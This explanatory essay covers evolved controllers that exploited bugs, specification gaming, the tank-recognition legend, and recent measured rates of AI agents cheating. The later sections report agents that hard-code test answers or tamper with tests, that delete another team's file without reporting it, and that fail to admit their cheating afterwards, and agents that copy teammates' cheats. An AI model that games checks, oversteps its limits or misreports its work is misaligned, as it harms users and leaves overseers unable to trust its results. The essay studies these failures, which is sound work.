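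The team evolved the controllers in three stages. The robot first had to avoid obstacles, then find a red and black target in an empty arena, and finally find the target among coloured cylinders that hid it from more than half of the floor. All ten runs succeeded at every stage, after averages of about 260, 1,230 and 5,590 generations. During evolution, the team simulated the robot's movements and surroundings but used real transistors. On the actual robot, the controllers the team measured scored 93 to 96 per cent of their simulation scores.

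Several precautions correspond to problems from 1994. The team hid everything above the arena walls from the visual inputs, in case a controller came to depend on objects elsewhere in the room. They also covered the skylights. When they found that a bug had left the robot's front proximity sensors almost useless, they built the fault into the simulation so controllers would evolve to work without those sensors.

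They also softened the old rule of counting only the worst trial. Each controller had six trials, and its worst result counted six times as much as its best:

F = (f₁ + 2f₂ + 3f₃ + 4f₄ + 5f₅ + 6f₆) / 21

Here f₁ is the best score and f₆ the worst. A controller with five perfect scores of 1 and one score of 0 would get 0.71, compared with 0.83 under a plain average and 0 under the 1994 rule.

One controller for the cluttered arena still relied on an incidental cue. It normally drove in a curve and straightened up when an input on its front right detected a group of white cylinders, which was enough to bring it to the target. The team had meant the cylinders as obstacles, not landmarks, and had varied their positions by only 3 cm during evolution. Even so, the controller still found the target when the team moved the target to two other places, and when they removed part of a barrier, so it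 had not simply memorised a route.

Garvie and colleagues also ran into Thompson's problem when they evolved ten obstacle-avoiding controllers using only the top half of the transistor array. All ten failed when moved to the bottom half, including one that had driven neat laps of the arena but now spun on the spot. They then ran the experiment ten more times, assigning each trial at random to one half or the other, and every run produced a controller that worked in both. They had only one chip, so they could not test whether the same method would make a circuit work on another.

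The last unexpected result came from circuits that the team evolved to distinguish the spoken words "charge" and "move". Scores would rise for a while and then suddenly drop across the whole population. The likely cause was electric charge that built up in the chip over repeated tests. Some circuits did better with the charge present and spread through the population, until a new variant discharged it and their scores collapsed. The testing procedure had let one candidate's test affect the next, so the team began loading random configurations onto the chip between tests. After that, every solution they found kept its score over long testing.

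## How have surprising evolved solutions been retold as warnings about AI?

Harvey and colleagues reported their broken touch sensors in a footnote. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), most such mishaps were never published. Researchers usually fixed the bug, changed the experiment and published only the version that worked. They told the original story to colleagues or used it to liven up a talk, and people could easily garble or forget it.

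The paper's organisers wanted a written record, so they sent a call for submissions to mailing lists for digital evolution, a field that includes evolutionary robotics, evolved circuits and programs that reproduce inside a computer. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

### Four kinds of surprise

Lehman and colleagues called a result surprising if it differed significantly from what the experimenter had expected, and they sorted the anecdotes into four categories.

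Misspecified fitness functions reward something other than what the experimenter wanted. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling was an easy way to pick up speed. He solved the problem by letting each creature collapse before scoring began.

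Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, so he scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well simply by being tall. His first correction was to score the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, but some of the next creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold without jumping. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, and it kicked off and toppled head-first so that its foot swung up into the air.

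"Unintended debugging" covers controllers and programs that exploit an error in the simulator or the hardware. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it caught a cable on a carrier deck. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or its pilot and gave a perfect score.

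The third category contains valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury, so they evolved a separate gait for every combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no robot could walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the simulated robot turned onto its back and walked on its elbows.

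The last category covers results that resemble biology. Tom Ray's Tierra was a population of self-copying programs that competed for computer time. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened, but parasites evolved the first time it ran without crashing. These were short programs that had no copying code of their own and used their neighbours' instead.

### The Sussex work in the collection

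The gantry robot is not among the 32 anecdotes. Neither the preprint nor the version that Lehman and colleagues published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020 cites Harvey, Husbands and Cliff.

The Sussex case in the collection is Thompson's tone circuit, which Lehman and colleagues place among the valid solutions that exceeded expectations, not among the misspecified fitness functions. Thompson got the circuit he wanted, one that could tell the tones apart, and they found its method remarkable.

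Thompson was not one of the co-authors, so this story is second-hand, and it differs a little from his 1996 paper:

| | Thompson's account | The retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The circuit made only brief errors when it was warmer or colder than during evolution | It worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory |
| Unconnected cells | He tested cells one at a time and found that some of those he needed had no path to the output | He disabled everything outside the main circuit, assuming that this would have no effect, and performance fell |
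| Mechanism | Perhaps the shared power supply, perhaps electromagnetic coupling | Some kind of electromagnetic coupling |

The retelling gets the main result right, but it presents a guess about the mechanism as fact and describes a careful search for the important cells as a sudden discovery. These changes make the story a bit neater, and they appear even in a collection whose organisers wanted to prevent such errors.

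Another anecdote is closer to what happened on the gantry. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm when evolution suddenly began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The controllers still reached their targets by turning the elbow slowly away and whipping it back so that the whole arm swung round. The gantry controllers had likewise managed their task without touch sensors that the researchers thought were working. Lehman and colleagues classify the arm case as unintended debugging.

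In the other anecdote, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects at random in every generation so that networks could not evolve with the answer built in. But they always alternated food and poison, which gave the networks an incidental cue. This produced high-scoring networks that ignored nearly all of their sensory input and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

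The food experiment went wrong because its trials were predictable, not because of its fitness formula, and the same was true of the gantry controllers that chased reflected light. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless classed it as a case of a misspecified fitness function, so their category is broader than its name suggests.

### From evolved creatures to specification gaming

Lehman and colleagues connected these cases to AI safety themselves. Researchers in that field worry about systems optimising a reward that looks sensible but leads to perverse results, and the misspecified fitness functions gave them concrete examples. The paper also advises experimenters to expect their fitness function to be flawed, look for loopholes as an opponent would, and regularly watch what the evolved solutions do instead of relying on the scores.

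In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind defined the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples from existing lists and other researchers. Most of the cases they discussed came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The article does not mention the gantry robot.

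One example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over instead, which put its bottom face on top.

Having people judge the results can fail too. Another agent, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, so the person watching thought it had succeeded.

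Krakovna and colleagues placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with failures such as the flipped block at one end and successes such as a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo at the other. The move, AlphaGo's 37th in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues admitted that they had no objective way of telling the two kinds of solution apart.

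Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers intended, which a short retelling easily leaves out. Flipping the block counts as gaming only because the researchers wanted a stack rather than an upside-down block. Classifying an old experiment therefore requires finding out what its designers wanted, preferably from something they wrote at the time.

The DeepMind definition is also broad because it counts the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. By this definition, presenting food and poison alternately is a specification mistake even if the scoring formula is correct. Designers therefore have to think about everything that shapes the result. But the word "specification" then includes things that nobody specified, and covers almost anything that can go wrong in an experiment.

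### A legend about tanks

Many people have told a similar story, in which the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network seemed to work perfectly until somebody noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather instead.

The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of this story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that it probably never happened. The details vary a great deal:

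- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, told it in 2008 with tanks photographed on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones.
- In a 2011 talk by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the two rolls of film had come out differently, so that one set of pictures was slightly darker.
- Blay Whitby's 2012 introduction to AI, which calls the story an urban myth, has tanks in the morning and an empty range after lunch, and the network used the angle of the shadows.
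- In a 2017 *New York Times* article, the network had to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones.

Yudkowsky warned his readers that he had never found the original source and that the story might not be true. Branwen and several others searched for more than five years and found only people citing each other. The earliest full versions date from 1992. Branwen traced the story's probable origin to a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about what some early image-recognition research might have picked up. The researchers had built their set of photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

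A true story can change in the same way when retold. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, to test whether people would spot the fault after seeing an explanation of its decisions. Nearly all of them did. A year later, a writer retold this as a case of a network learning the wrong thing by accident.

Branwen thinks biased training data is a real problem but that the tank story exaggerates it, and recommends using real examples instead. The gantry controllers that failed when the daylight changed would be a good example, since the people who evolved them reported the failure themselves.

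### How much can anecdotes prove?

Collecting first-hand accounts, as Lehman and colleagues did, is a good way to guard against legends. Sims described his own falling creatures and Feldt his own aircraft experiment, which makes it much more likely that the events happened. A single true case is enough to refute the idea that an optimiser can find only what its designer had in mind.

The collection is much weaker evidence about how often such things happen. Its organisers asked for surprising stories and then chose the best, a selection they called "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Ninety submissions might come from a thousand experiments or from a hundred thousand, and the difference would matter greatly to someone deciding whether to trust an evolved controller. Lehman and colleagues still concluded that the number and variety of stories suggest surprise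 is common. They may be right, and their experience in the field lends the claim some support, but the stories alone cannot establish it. They themselves propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

The collection also mixes loopholes with successes. Of its 27 headings, some of which cover more than one case, 11 concern misspecified fitness functions or unintended debugging. The other 16 cover valid solutions, evolved art and design, and similarities to biology. This mixture is reasonable in a paper about creativity, but anyone who cites the whole collection as evidence that optimisation produces results designers don't want is including many that the designers welcomed.

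Recent anecdotes have the same limits. *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, a website that gathers public complaints about AI agents, had 3,607 reports. The site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* labels them "Reports, not verified events". A language model sorted the reports into categories and classed 217 of them, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking, which means getting a high score or passing a check without doing the task properly. The proportion of all uses that go wrong in this way could be far lower, and can't be calculated without knowing how many uses there were.

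Still, such failures are easy to find in current evolutionary research. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student using a genetic algorithm to evolve soft robots in simulation. The best score rose over the generations, then levelled off, as it should when evolution is working well. The student's supervisor knew that the task was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. In the video, the robot flew away because it had evolved to exploit a bug in the simulated physics. The supervisor recommended the collection by Lehman and colleagues to readers and drew the same lesson, that researchers should watch the behaviour as well as the score.

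### Measured rates

People who warn about AI now have more recent examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their code, or tamper with the tests. The report draws on evaluations by AI developers and independent researchers, and several groups have now measured how often this happens.

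In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives each one's average over 25 scenarios. As Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the results were:

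| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Here "cheating" covers more than exploiting the scoring system. In one scenario, the agent was told to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It followed the instruction literally, deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

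These figures address the complaint that nobody knows the rate, but only for language-model agents. Such agents receive their tasks in words, often with explicit rules about what they may do, whereas a controller on the gantry received no instructions. The 8 per cent rate for Gemini 4 Neon therefore can't be used to estimate how often evolutionary experiments go wrong.

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a computer system, within set limits. Every model cheated in some runs. Over 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be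 due to chance.

The AI Security Institute found that, when asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Some described what they had done as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on test conditions. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple protections in the test environment reduced the cheating rate by 88 per cent, from about 6.5 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, without reducing the number of tasks the models completed.

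Seeing other agents cheat can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

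All these measurements depend on recognising a cheat, and Efroni (2026) pointed out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore planted loopholes in a set of coding and command-line tasks, so that a program could detect when an agent used one. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent that finds a different one, as Feldt's braking software did, could still go unnoticed until somebody becomes suspicious of its score.
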